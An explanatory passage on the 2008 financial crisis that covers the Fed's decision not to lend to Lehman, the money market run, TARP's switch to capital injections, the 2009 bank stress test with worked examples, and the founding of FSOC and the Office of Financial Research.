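After the AIG loan, officials had to explain why they had refused one to Lehman. According to ProMarket's summary, they said they wanted to save the firm, but it had too little collateral for the Federal Reserve to lend legally. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent four years checking this explanation against the documents. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) concludes that the Federal Reserve had the legal authority to lend to Lehman and refused for other reasons.

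Ball's main evidence is what officials discussed at the time. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Fed and Lehman*, Ball reports that a substantial record of their deliberations survives and contains no sign that they examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate. Ball (2018) adds in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* that before the bankruptcy they talked extensively about lending to Lehman, but hardly mentioned collateral or legal authority until afterwards.

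He also did the calculation that he could not find in the record, and an opinion piece in The Hindu sets it out. Lehman had about $570 billion in liabilities and roughly the same amount in assets. Long-term debt that lenders could not call in at once made up $115 billion of the liabilities. If everyone else had demanded their money, Lehman would have needed $455 billion, and it had about $570 billion of assets to offer as security.

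A firm can be insolvent and still have enough collateral for a loan. If Lehman's assets were worth $500 billion, it was insolvent by $70 billion. A loan of $455 billion would still have been fully covered, and the long-term lenders would have taken the loss. The Federal Reserve would have lost money only if the assets were worth about 20 percent less than Lehman claimed. This assumes that Lehman could have pledged everything it owned. Lehman's figures may also be unreliable, given what Valukas found about its reported liquidity.

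Ball's VoxEU column *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* compares the Federal Reserve's treatment of Lehman with its treatment of AIG, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion against collateral that included shares in privately held insurance companies, which are hard to value and might have been worth less than the loan. It denied Lehman's London securities unit access to its lending facility for dealers, which forced the unit into default, but a week later it gave that access to the London units of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Officials could reply that those two firms were stronger. Both were then becoming bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

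Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* does not accept Ball's legal or economic arguments. It questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Federal Reserve could lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. Swagel concedes that the Federal Reserve could in principle have lent against any assets Lehman had not already pledged. He thinks this would not have saved the firm and would have concentrated the losses on its other creditors, though it might have bought time for an orderly closure. By some estimates, the disorderly bankruptcy cost creditors billions of dollars.

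The record supports Ball's narrower claim, that officials did not base their decision on an analysis of the collateral. Someone may have done a rough valuation that weekend without writing it down. But if the collateral was the reason they refused a loan, officials should be able to produce the figures, and The Hindu's columnist is right to be surprised that they have not. The record does not show that a loan would have been safe, because that depends on what the assets were worth on the day. It is even more doubtful that a loan would have prevented the panic, since other firms were losing money on similar assets. In his book *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball attributes the decision to political pressure and to officials underestimating the damage. The good mood at the Treasury on the Monday fits the second explanation.

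### The meeting of 16 September

The FOMC met on Tuesday morning, before the AIG rescue. Bernanke arrived late, and Geithner stayed away to deal with AIG. To save time, Bernanke asked members for their views on interest rates in a single round, before they had heard everyone else. Dudley told them to look at his charts later and described what markets were doing that morning. According to the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*, share prices worldwide had fallen more than 4 percent since Sunday evening. Banks borrowing dollars overnight in London were paying 6.44 percent, while the FOMC's target rate was 2 percent.

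The economic forecast was much less alarming. The staff had left their projection for the second half of 2008 almost unchanged, lowered 2009 slightly and still expected slow growth in the fourth quarter. Dave Stockton, the chief forecaster, said retail sales had been much weaker than expected but stronger inventories and trade had offset this. "I don't think we've seen a significant change in the basic outlook," he told the committee. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm scornful of the Federal Reserve, reproduces his remarks. The Commerce Department later found that output had fallen at an annual rate of 8.3 percent in the fourth quarter, or about 2 percent in three months. This was the sharpest drop since 1958, as Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014) reports.

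Stockton's staff were not unusually bad forecasters. The Congressional Budget Office also missed the collapse in a forecast it released in the first week of September, and part of the fall in output came from events after the meeting. But *Evidence on Outcomes* (Liang, McConnell and Swagel, 2018) describes how the Federal Reserve's forecasts were late throughout the crisis. The staff first forecast a recession in March 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed. They expected it to be shallow, and in October, during the panic, they still expected it to be mild. They forecast an unusually severe recession only when activity was already plunging. Liang, McConnell and Swagel, who all held senior posts during the crisis, warn that hindsight makes such events look more predictable than they were.

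A forecast can be more useful if it also covers a worse-than-expected case. The Treasury had tried this in February 2008. Its economists expected unemployment of 5.5 to 6 percent by the end of the year, or 6.5 percent and more if financial markets did worse than expected. Unemployment reached 7.2 percent in December and 8.1 percent by February 2009. Swagel explains that the models were linear, so doubling a shock doubled its effect. A linear model leaves out fire sales, in which a somewhat larger shock can do far more damage.

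The committee kept its interest rate at 2 percent and called both slower growth and inflation significant concerns. Bernanke thought the cuts made earlier in the year were "looking pretty good". He was more worried about the financial system and warned that "we are not by any means away from significant systemic risk", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis*.

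His best-known remark from that day was about rescues. According to Carrier Management (2014), he was weighing the moral hazard of case-by-case rescues, which can encourage other firms to take risks, against the severe consequences of doing nothing. He told the committee that ideally the government would decide before a crisis when it would intervene and on what terms. It had not done so, and events were moving quickly. "Frankly, I am decidedly confused and very muddled about this," he said, in the passage quoted by the Levy Institute. He needed a policy that Congress and the regulators should have worked out years earlier, and more data on Lehman or AIG would not have resolved his confusion.

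### The run on money market funds

A money market fund buys short-term debt and lets investors withdraw a dollar for every dollar they put in. The Reserve Primary Fund had bought Lehman's commercial paper and notes, and in the week of the bankruptcy its losses pushed the value of a share below $1, which is called breaking the buck. Investors in other funds could still get their full dollar if they left early, and many did. Between 5 and 19 September they withdrew about $200 billion net, more than 7 percent of the funds' assets. The funds hoarded cash and stopped buying commercial paper, which large companies relied on to pay their bills.

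The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to judge how far this would spread and how to stop it. They could see that the overnight rate on asset-backed commercial paper had risen from 2.4 percent on Friday 12 September to 5.7 percent the following Wednesday. They were also getting telephone calls from companies that said they could not borrow at all and might not make payroll. Swagel admits that economists found this hard to believe, because a sound company should be able to borrow from someone if it offers a high enough rate. But the callers' account was supported by sales of commercial paper lasting more than 80 days, which fell from $13.7 billion on 12 September to $2.4 billion a week later. He suggests that once the funds stopped buying, other investors needed time to study the paper before they could take over. The calls were better evidence than the quoted rate in a market that was closing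 down, because the rate covered only the loans that were still being made.

Officials could also see that companies shut out of the market would next draw on their emergency credit lines, and that banks would have to fund all of those lines at once. Staff at the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the New York Fed worked on options late into Wednesday night. On Friday morning the Treasury guaranteed investors' money in the funds, and the Federal Reserve announced loans that let the funds raise cash without dumping their assets.

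Banks immediately spotted a flaw in the guarantee. It made money market funds safer than large bank deposits, so depositors began moving their money into the funds. The Treasury then limited the guarantee to money invested before a fixed date, as Bernanke explained in the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008). On the same call, Geithner described work to expand the loans, which were barely a week old.

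No other fund failed after the guarantee, and Swagel expected taxpayers to profit from the fees. But confidence did not return completely. A chart for the late October meeting, in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008), showed that the assets of prime funds, which buy companies' debt, had fallen sharply.

### From buying assets to injecting capital

By Thursday 18 September Paulson wanted to support the whole financial system. He and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the economy was in severe danger, and two days later the Treasury sent a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. This became the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. The Treasury based the amount on a simple analysis. US firms held about $1 trillion of mortgages and another $1 trillion of mortgage securities and similar products, and the Treasury thought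 that buying about a third of the total would get these assets trading again and raise their prices.

Many academic economists objected that banks were short of capital, and that buying their assets would provide capital only if the government overpaid. The bank in the earlier example has assets of 100, debts of 96 and capital of 4. If the Treasury pays 10 for securities worth 10, the bank exchanges securities for cash and its capital is still 4, whereas paying 10 for new shares raises its capital to 14. Swagel replied that the announcement alone would raise prices. If the bank holds 40 in mortgage securities and their price rises 10 percent, its capital doubles to 8 before the Treasury has bought anything. His reply is correct, but it depends on the price rise lasting.

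The Treasury planned to buy securities through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price, and university experts helped design the auctions. Congress then required sellers to include warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later. If a security is worth $10 and the seller's warrants are worth $2, the seller will ask $12 for both. Another bank may ask a different price for an identical security because its warrants are worth more or less, so the Treasury could no longer compare bids directly.

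Markets fell sharply before any auctions took place. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. Congress passed an amended version on 3 October, and the Dow Jones index fell 18 percent the following week. The gap between the rate on one-month loans between banks and the expected overnight rate, a common measure of banks' fear of lending to one another, rose from about 2.5 percentage points to nearly 3.5.

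Paulson now favoured injecting capital. Treasury staff had been working on terms under which private investors would put in matching amounts, but few investors were willing. Between 9 and 13 October, the staff wrote new terms for the government to invest alone. The chief executives of the nine largest US banks accepted these terms at the Treasury on 13 October, though the government had no legal power to force them to. The FDIC also began guaranteeing new bank debt.

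The Treasury's plan from the spring had already identified the shortage of capital, so the switch did not come from a new discovery. Swagel insists that Paulson truly meant to buy assets, and gives two reasons why he started there. House Republicans would never have voted to let the government buy stakes in banks, and Paulson himself thought government ownership was a bad idea, though he changed his mind in about three weeks.

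Capital and guarantees together helped to stop the panic, but no one can separate their effects from those of the other programmes. Liang and colleagues report that US output per person fell 5.5 percent over six quarters, compared with an average of 9.6 percent over almost three years in past banking crises in advanced economies. The capital injections did not settle doubts about particular banks. Citigroup and Bank of America both needed more help, and investors did not see official estimates of each large bank's losses until the 2009 stress test.

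### What improvisation did well and what held it back

Officials acted and corrected mistakes quickly in these weeks. On its 29 September call, the FOMC raised the limit on its dollar lending to foreign central banks from $290 billion to $620 billion. Bernanke noted that the three staff members briefing the committee had worked all night.

One of them had spent the weekend on Wachovia, a large bank that was losing about $1 billion of deposits a day and had enough cash to last until about Thursday. Wachovia's capital ratios still looked strong, and officials worried that its closure would make investors doubt similar banks. Unlike Lehman, it was a bank with insured deposits, so officials had a legal procedure to follow. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury agreed to invoke an exception for systemic risk that nobody had used before, and the FDIC took bids from two buyers. Under the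 winning bid, Citigroup would bear the first $54 billion of losses on a $312 billion portfolio and the FDIC the rest. The FDIC estimated that it would lose little or nothing. Wells Fargo, the other bidder, bought Wachovia instead, but the weekend's work had produced a loss estimate and a way to keep the bank open.

There was no such procedure for Lehman or AIG. Liang and colleagues stress that officials could not take many of the most effective measures until Congress passed a law on 3 October. Swagel thinks Paulson and Bernanke's public warnings, given to get the law passed, must have frightened households and companies into cutting their spending, although he cannot say by how much. Lack of time explains the crude guarantees for AIG and the money market funds. The Treasury's disorganisation made things worse, and Swagel admits that nearly every action the Treasury took had side effects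 it had not fully foreseen.

The judgment that markets were ready for Lehman to fail was an error of analysis. Officials had known since March that the firm might fail, which gave them six months to find out who held its short-term debt. A law for closing failed nonbanks would have given them better choices that weekend, but they still would not have known that a money market fund was about to break the buck.

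## The bank stress test of 2009 and its annual successors

By February 2009 the Treasury had put capital into the largest US banks and the FDIC was guaranteeing their new debt. Investors still could not tell how much more the banks would lose, and officials had hinted that the government might nationalise some of them. On 10 February the Treasury announced that supervisors would test the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time. It promised capital to any that needed more and could not raise it privately.

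A stress test estimates whether a firm would have enough capital left after a specified severe scenario. The New York Fed's 2008 tests of Lehman had measured whether the firm had enough cash to survive a run, whereas the 2009 Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) measured whether a bank had enough capital to survive a long recession. Supervisors published the figures for each bank, although they normally keep examination findings confidential.

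All 19 domestic bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets had to take part in the 2009 stress test. Together they held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system and more than half of the loans. They included the former investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

### From a scenario to a capital shortfall

Supervisors began with two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, according to the Federal Reserve's paper on the test's design, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The baseline was the average of three surveys of professional forecasters. The "more adverse" scenario was a deeper and longer recession.

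| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The more adverse scenario assumed that unemployment would average 10.3 percent in 2010. Judging by forecasters' past errors, supervisors put the chance of unemployment at least that high at roughly 10 percent, and they did not intend the scenario as a worst case. By the time supervisors published the method in late April, forecasters had raised their prediction for 2010 to 9.3 percent, so the more adverse scenario had become more likely.

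Banks then estimated their losses on 12 categories of loan. Supervisors gave them a range of two-year loss rates for each category, and a bank needed strong evidence to use a lower rate. The adverse range was 7 to 8.5 percent for first mortgages as a group and 18 to 20 percent for credit cards. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts checked the submissions, compared the banks with one another and adjusted the estimates. For mortgages, they collected the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the location of the house and the year of the loan. These data let them account for the careless lending that the Treasury's foreclosure model of 2007 had left out.

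For most loans, supervisors counted as losses only what borrowers would fail to repay. They ignored falls in the loans' market price, reasoning that a bank with stable deposits can keep a loan until it is due. They treated trading positions more harshly, requiring the five banks with more than $100 billion of trading assets to reprice their positions as if the market moves of the second half of 2008 had happened again, all at once.

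The next step was to estimate income before losses, which is interest and fees minus running costs. The New York Fed economist Hirtle recalls in *The past and future of supervisory stress testing design* that public discussion before the results had concentrated on losses alone. But a bank keeps earning money in a recession, and those earnings absorb part of its losses. Hirtle counts modelling this income among the test's innovations and says it has remained difficult. The supervisors used their own figure if it was lower than the bank's. They also deducted whatever the bank would need to add to its reserves to cover expected losses in 2011.

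The last step combined the estimates:

**Closing capital ratio = (opening capital + income before losses − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets**

Supervisors compared two measures of capital with a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted so that safer ones count for less. Tier 1 capital includes common shareholders' equity and some other items, such as preferred shares. Tier 1 common capital is mainly the common equity, which takes losses first. Under the more adverse scenario, a bank had to have Tier 1 capital of at least 6 percent of risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 common capital of at least 4 percent at the end of 2010.

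For example, if a hypothetical bank, C, counts mortgages at half their value and all other assets in full, it has risk-weighted assets of 500.

| Bank C's assets | Amount | Two-year loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Business loans | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| Commercial property loans | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Credit card loans | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Securities and trading | 50 | 4% | 2 |
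| **Total** | **600** | | **50** |

C begins with common capital of 25 and preferred shares of 25. Over two years it earns 35, before losses and after additions to its reserves. The example leaves out tax and preferred dividends, which supervisors included.

| | Tier 1 common | All Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening capital | 25 | 50 |
| Plus income before losses | 35 | 35 |
| Minus losses | 50 | 50 |
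| **Closing capital** | **10** | **35** |
| As a share of 500 | 2% | 7% |
| Target | 4% | 6% |
| **Shortfall** | **10** | **None** |

C has enough capital overall but too little common equity, and it must add 10. This shortfall is sensitive to the loss rates. If mortgages lose 12 percent instead of 8, C loses another 8 and its shortfall rises to 18.

C could also reach 4 percent by halving its risk-weighted assets to 250, but if many banks did that at once, they could start a fire sale. Supervisors avoided this by setting the shortfall as an amount of capital, so a bank could not reduce it by selling loans at book value. Hanson and his co-authors described this macroprudential approach.

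A bank with a shortfall had 30 days to write a plan and until 9 November 2009 to carry it out. It could apply to the Treasury at once and delay taking the money while it looked for private investors. Under the terms Ross, Rhee and Metrick describe in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*, the Treasury would buy preferred shares paying a 9 percent dividend, which the bank could convert into common shares with its regulator's approval. The conversion price was 10 percent below the share price of 9 February, the day before the announcement. The bank would also have to accept limits on executive pay, dividends and share buybacks. The Treasury meant these terms to encourage banks to find private capital instead.

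### What supervisors found in 2009

Supervisors published the results on 7 May in the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). They projected that the 19 banks would lose $599 billion over two years in the more adverse scenario. Loans accounted for about $455 billion of this, or 9.1 percent of the banks' loans, a higher two-year loss rate than US commercial banks had suffered even in the early 1930s. Supervisors expected the banks to have $363 billion of income, after additions to reserves, to help absorb the losses.

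The banks as a group were in the same position as C. They passed the first target comfortably and failed the second. They began with $837 billion of Tier 1 capital, of which only $413 billion was Tier 1 common, and $7.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The formula leaves them with about 8.5 percent Tier 1 and 3.1 percent Tier 1 common, if one ignores tax and preferred dividends and allows for $64 billion of losses that some banks had already recorded when they bought other firms.

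Nine of the 19 banks needed no more capital. The other ten were short by $185 billion based on their figures for the end of 2008, but sales of businesses, exchanges of shares and better earnings early in 2009 cut the shortfall to $75 billion. Citigroup's fell from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, largely because it was exchanging preferred shares for common ones. The exchange was an improvement because common equity takes losses first, but it brought in no new money. Bank of America had the largest remaining shortfall, at $33.9 billion. Wells Fargo needed $13.7 billion and the car lender GMAC $11.5 billion.

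The results also involved some bargaining. A Wall Street Journal article cited by Ross and colleagues reported that banks had won concessions and the Federal Reserve had cut billions of dollars from some of its initial estimates. A supervisor should correct an estimate that a bank shows to be wrong, but investors could not tell whether a given change was a correction or a favour.

Some academics and market participants complained that the adverse scenario was too mild. They had a point about unemployment, which reached 10 percent in October 2009, but loan losses were lower than the test had projected. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) compared the banks' actual losses in 2009 with half of the test's two-year loss rates. The banks lost 1.9 percent on first mortgages, against at least 3.5 percent in the test, and 2.3 percent on commercial property loans, against at least 4.5 percent.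 Losses on credit cards were 10.1 percent, just above the test's range of 9 to 10 percent. GMAC lost more in several categories in one year than supervisors had projected for two.

Halving the rates is crude, as GAO acknowledges, because losses don't arrive evenly. The lower figures are evidence against the charge that supervisors set the loss rates low to make the banks look healthy. But they don't prove that the rates were too cautious, because the government was also supporting the economy and helping borrowers refinance.

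### Information or the promise of money

Bernanke (2013), in the speech *Stress Testing Banks*, called the 2009 test one of the crisis's critical turning points because it provided "credible information about prospective losses at banks", which he thought calmed investors. The best-known attempt to check this is *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, an event study by Morgan, Peristiani and Savino. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return a statistical model would predict. If the difference is large, the announcement probably gave investors new information.

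Morgan (2011), in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, summarises the study, which covers four announcements:

- the plan for a test, on 10 February;
- the terms of the Treasury's capital, and Bernanke's assurance that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks, on 23 to 25 February;
- the method, in late April;
- the results, on 7 May.

Investors had worked out which banks were weak well before the Treasury announced the test. Early in 2009, the shares of the ten banks that turned out to have capital shortfalls had already fallen behind those of the other nine. When supervisors published the results, the weak banks' shares rose. Morgan and his colleagues had expected them to fall, and suspected that they rose because the shortfalls were smaller than investors had feared.

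To test this, they estimated the shortfall investors had expected at each bank from how its shares reacted to the February assurance, which should have mattered only to banks that investors thought would need capital. After they allowed for the expected shortfall, banks with larger announced shortfalls had lower returns. So investors already knew which banks were short of capital, but they learned from the announcement how large the shortfalls were.

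The finding is persuasive about the size of the shortfalls, although it rests on only 19 banks and an indirect measure of expectations. It doesn't show that information alone ended the panic. In February, the government assured shareholders that it would supply capital on known terms and would not take over their banks because of the results. That assurance also raised the weak banks' shares relative to the others, even though it contained no new figures on losses.

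Credit rating agencies also gave government support a lot of weight in their ratings. According to Ross and colleagues, Moody's raised its ratings of the six largest banks' deposits and senior debt because it expected the government to support them. Standard & Poor's said it would have rated Citigroup four notches lower without government help. Some critics concluded that the $100 billion threshold had created an official list of banks too big to fail.

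However, government money alone had not been enough, since investors still doubted some banks after the capital injections of October 2008. The announcement of 10 February did not help at first either. Liang and colleagues report that financial strains grew again in February and March, partly because the new administration's plan seemed unclear. The main measures of banks' credit risk fell after the stress test results came out, and the tested banks raised about $120 billion of new equity in 2009.

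No bank applied for the Treasury's capital. Nine of the ten raised what they needed privately, and GMAC got government money through a programme for the car industry. The Treasury saw the lack of applications as a sign of success, but the 9 percent dividend and the limits on pay also gave banks reason not to apply. The Treasury's promise may still have mattered a great deal, because private investors who bought new shares in May knew that it would supply the rest of the shortfall if others held back.

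The Treasury's promise of capital also made the results safer to publish. GAO reports the concern that disclosing a bank's weakness when no federal capital was available to support it could set off a run. A government that cannot cover a large capital shortfall therefore has a reason not to find one. Investors know this, so the promise made the results easier for them to believe. Because the promise had both effects, it is impossible to tell how much of the calm came from the published results and how much from the promised capital.

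Europe's early stress tests show how such an exercise can fail. The European Union ran crisis tests in 2009, 2010 and 2011, and Ireland and Spain later ran their own, according to *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*. Ireland's two largest banks passed the 2010 test, yet within months the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The European Union had no common fund for putting capital into banks, so each government had to support its own. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* tracks the cost of insuring government debt as well as bank share prices. The cost of insuring government debt matters because a government's promise of capital is credible only if the government can afford to keep it.

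But the European tests do not isolate the effect of the backstop. Ireland's banks passed because the estimates of their losses were too low, and a larger fund would not have corrected those estimates. Heitz and Wheeler note that research on how share prices reacted to the US and European tests has reached mixed conclusions about how informative the tests were.

### How a crisis measure became an annual one

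The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, made stress tests a permanent part of supervision. The Federal Reserve had to test bank holding companies with at least $50 billion of assets, and these companies also had to run their own tests twice a year. Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion only had to test themselves. InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) describes the change in purpose as "from wartime to peacetime". The Treasury's offer of capital had closed in November 2009, so the annual tests lacked the special backstop that accompanied the first one.

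By 2013 the exercise had two parts. The Federal Reserve estimated each bank's capital after a severe recession, using much the same method as in 2009. It also judged, in the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), whether the bank could measure its own risks and whether its plan for dividends, share buybacks and new capital was sound. If the Federal Reserve objected to the plan, the bank could not increase its payments to shareholders without permission. This linked the test to capital rules. A bank comfortably above its minimum capital ratio had to keep more of its profits if it would fall below that minimum in the scenario.

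Bank C illustrates the link. Suppose it has added the 10 it needed and now has common capital of 35, or 7 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If it faces the same losses and income again, it ends with 20, exactly at the 4 percent target. If it paid a dividend of 5 first, it would end with 15, or 3 percent. An examiner looking only at C's current ratio would see the dividend lower it from 7 to 6 percent and might approve, but the stress test gives a reason to refuse.

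The annual tests also required far more data. In 2009 supervisors started from the banks' own loss estimates because they had no time to build a full set of independent ones. By 2013 the Federal Reserve was collecting data on more than 350 million household loans, including mortgages and credit cards, and more than 200,000 commercial loans. It used over 40 models to estimate losses and income. Separate Federal Reserve staff checked the models, and a council of outside experts advised on them. GAO had found that banks' internal tests before 2009 did not cover their portfolios comprehensively, so producing these data also forced banks to learn more about their own exposures.

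Once the emergency had passed, supervisors faced a new problem in setting the scenarios. If they made each one a little worse than current forecasts, the test would be easiest in a boom, when banks should prepare for a downturn, and hardest in a recession, when they should use their capital to keep lending. Bernanke said the Federal Reserve would therefore keep the scenario severe even when the economy was strong. This policy follows from the small model of Adrian and his colleagues, in which a fragile system looks healthiest in calm years.

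At the 18 firms in the 2013 test, Tier 1 common capital had doubled in the four years to December 2012, rising by nearly $400 billion. As a share of risk-weighted assets, it rose from 5.6 to 11.3 percent. Bernanke partly credited the tests and the reviews of capital planning. Recovering profits and tougher international capital standards also contributed, so the increase does not show how much the tests themselves contributed.

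Whether investors kept learning from the annual results is less clear. The average share-price reaction can hide what they learned. If the results raise one bank's shares by 3 percent and lower another's by 3 percent, the average reaction is zero even though investors in both banks received news. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner used methods that can detect such opposite movements and found that the Federal Reserve's tests produced information about both individual banks and the industry.

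### The limits that were known before 2020

The Federal Reserve tested all the banks against the same scenario. This made their results comparable and showed how one shock would affect them together, which GAO had faulted regulators for not examining before the crisis. But a bank can pass a test for a recession and still be vulnerable to a different shock. In 2023, the important shock missing from the tests was a fast rise in interest rates.

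The Federal Reserve had three replies. It added other shocks to the recession scenario, such as an unusually large fall in house prices or a worse downturn abroad. It also required banks to write scenarios for their own particular risks. And Bernanke argued that since some events are bound to be unforeseen, a healthy level of capital is the best protection. The last reply is the strongest, because capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it. The banks' own scenarios are a weaker safeguard, since managers who have overlooked a risk will probably leave it out when they write them.

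The tests also included little feedback between firms. The market shock contained price falls like those of late 2008, and supervisors estimated what banks would lose if their trading partners failed. But supervisors chose the price falls in advance, and the banks' responses did not alter them. In 2009 supervisors held each bank's risk-weighted assets at their end-2008 level, apart from adding assets they expected to return to its balance sheet, so the calculation did not include banks selling assets to repair their capital ratios.

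Adding up firms' losses in the official scenario can miss the losses that one firm's forced sales cause at another. Suppose the scenario includes a 2 percent fall in the price of the mortgage security that firms A and B from the earlier example both hold. Each loses 0.8 of its capital of 4, and both pass a test that requires only that capital stay positive. But if the loss frightens A's lenders and A has to sell, the price could fall by 10 percent and B would have no capital left. This possibility gives some support to Kress and Zhang's doubt about whether stress tests are really macroprudential.

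Supervisors knew that banks could make a downturn worse, and in 2009 they gave this as a reason for large capital buffers. More capital does help, because B would survive the 10 percent fall with 8 of capital instead of 4. The rule that banks should raise capital instead of shrinking also reduces forced selling. But supervisors could not tell from either measure how large the feedback would be, so they could not know whether the buffer was big enough. A capital test also doesn't show whether a bank can survive a run. By 2013 the Federal Reserve had begun to compare liquidity across some of the largest banks in a separate review.

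The tests left out most nonbanks. The Dodd-Frank Act extended them only to nonbanks that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a new body made up of the heads of the US financial regulators, designated as important to the financial system. The Federal Reserve could argue that the law allowed it to go no further, and that the tests captured part of the danger from nonbanks by covering banks' losses when trading partners did not pay. But a hedge fund that pays every bank in full can still do damage by selling so much of a security that the price collapses for everyone else. A capital test of the banks cannot show how likely such sales are.

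Finally, banks could learn to tailor their lending to the Federal Reserve's models. If the official model underestimates losses on commercial property loans, a bank that knows this can make more of these loans without lowering its test result. If every bank does the same, they are all exposed to the same mistake. Bernanke called this danger a "model monoculture". It was one reason the Federal Reserve did not publish its models in full, even though bankers complained that they were a "black box".

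The Federal Reserve tried to address the complaint by explaining the models in general terms and holding an annual conference on them. It also required banks to publish their own estimates of losses and income, which gave investors a second view. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still argues that the tests make banks manage risk in more similar ways and expose the whole system to weaknesses in the official models. It wants Congress to bar regulators from modeling risk and to set a simple, conservative capital requirement instead.

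A simple requirement would be harder to game through a model, but if it treated all assets as equally risky, a bank could meet it while moving into the riskiest loans. The Cato Institute's objection to a single official model is stronger than its case for having none. Keeping the models secret does not fully answer the objection to a single model, because a bank that sees its results every year can gradually work out which loans the Federal Reserve treats leniently.

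## The Office of Financial Research and the attempt to close data gaps, 2010 to 2019

The annual stress tests gave the Federal Reserve detailed figures on large banks but left out most nonbanks. To watch the financial system as a whole, the Dodd-Frank Act also created FSOC, the council of regulators, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury bureau that collects data and studies risks on FSOC's behalf. Congress created OFR because policymakers had discovered during the crisis how little they knew about finance outside the regulated banks, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*.

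### What the law created

Under the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (Congress's 2024 text), FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary (the chair), the heads of eight federal regulators, and an insurance expert whom the President appoints. OFR's director, the head of a new federal insurance office, and three state regulators attend without a vote. Unlike the President's Working Group of 2006, FSOC includes the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and several people who know insurance.

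GAO's *Financial Stability* (2012), an early audit, describes FSOC's powers. FSOC can place a nonbank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's distress could threaten the financial system, which no one could do to Lehman or AIG in 2008. It can also bring clearing houses and payment systems under closer oversight, recommend stricter rules for large firms, and vote on a Federal Reserve proposal to break up a firm that poses a "grave threat". But it cannot give its members orders, and the Treasury Secretary acknowledged that he could not force them to coordinate. The Federal Reserve has one of FSOC's ten votes, whereas central banks have more weight than any other member on the comparable British and European Union councils.

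OFR's powers, which U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out, correspond fairly closely to what officials had lacked in the crisis.

| Part of OFR | What it does | What officials lacked in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center | Collects firms' transactions and positions and shares them with FSOC's agencies | Anyone responsible for comparing firms that had different regulators |
| Research and Analysis Center | Measures risks across the system, evaluates stress tests and investigates market disruptions | Forecasting models with much finance in them, and figures on the run on Bear Stearns |
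| Power to require reports and issue subpoenas | Obtains data from any financial company | Figures from lightly regulated firms |
| Fees on large banks and on nonbanks that FSOC designates | Pay for the office without a yearly vote in Congress | Enough SEC staff to supervise the investment banks |

The power to require regular reports was probably more useful than the power to issue subpoenas. A subpoena could have alarmed Lehman's lenders as much as the special request that officials hesitated to make in August 2008.

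Both powers came with conditions. Before OFR asks a regulated company for a report, it must coordinate with the company's regulator and, whenever possible, use data the regulator already has. A subpoena requires a written finding that OFR needs the data and has coordinated in the same way. OFR can also write common data standards, but the law gives each FSOC agency three years to adopt them before OFR may apply them to that agency's firms. These conditions spare companies from filing the same figures twice, but they also made OFR depend on the agencies whose separate views it was supposed to combine.

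### A slow start

In the second quarter of 2011, almost a year after the law passed, OFR had seven employees. By August 2012 it had 112, about a quarter of them student interns or staff on loan from outside the Treasury. Managers aimed for 275 to 300 within two or three years. They told GAO that some candidates wanted to see which other researchers had joined before accepting a job. The President took 17 months to nominate a director, partly because few qualified people wanted a six-year term. Two years after the law passed, the Senate had still not confirmed the nominee.

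FSOC began work sooner but had no systematic way of finding risks. Its Systemic Risk Committee asked the agencies' staff to suggest threats to discuss and received 40 suggestions in December 2011. GAO objected that this might turn up only risks that some agency had already noticed. In the example of firms A and B, SEC staff could have suggested A's borrowing and Federal Reserve staff B's thin capital, but neither would have known that the two firms held the same security. GAO wanted the agencies to use a common set of indicators. OFR had begun circulating such a set that February, the forerunner of its published risk gauges.

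FSOC's first annual report listed more than 30 threats without ranking them. GAO also complained that the council kept no detailed record of its discussions. Researchers had used the FOMC's transcripts to study what the committee misunderstood before 2008, but nobody could study FSOC the same way using the minutes it was releasing in 2012.

### A common code for each firm

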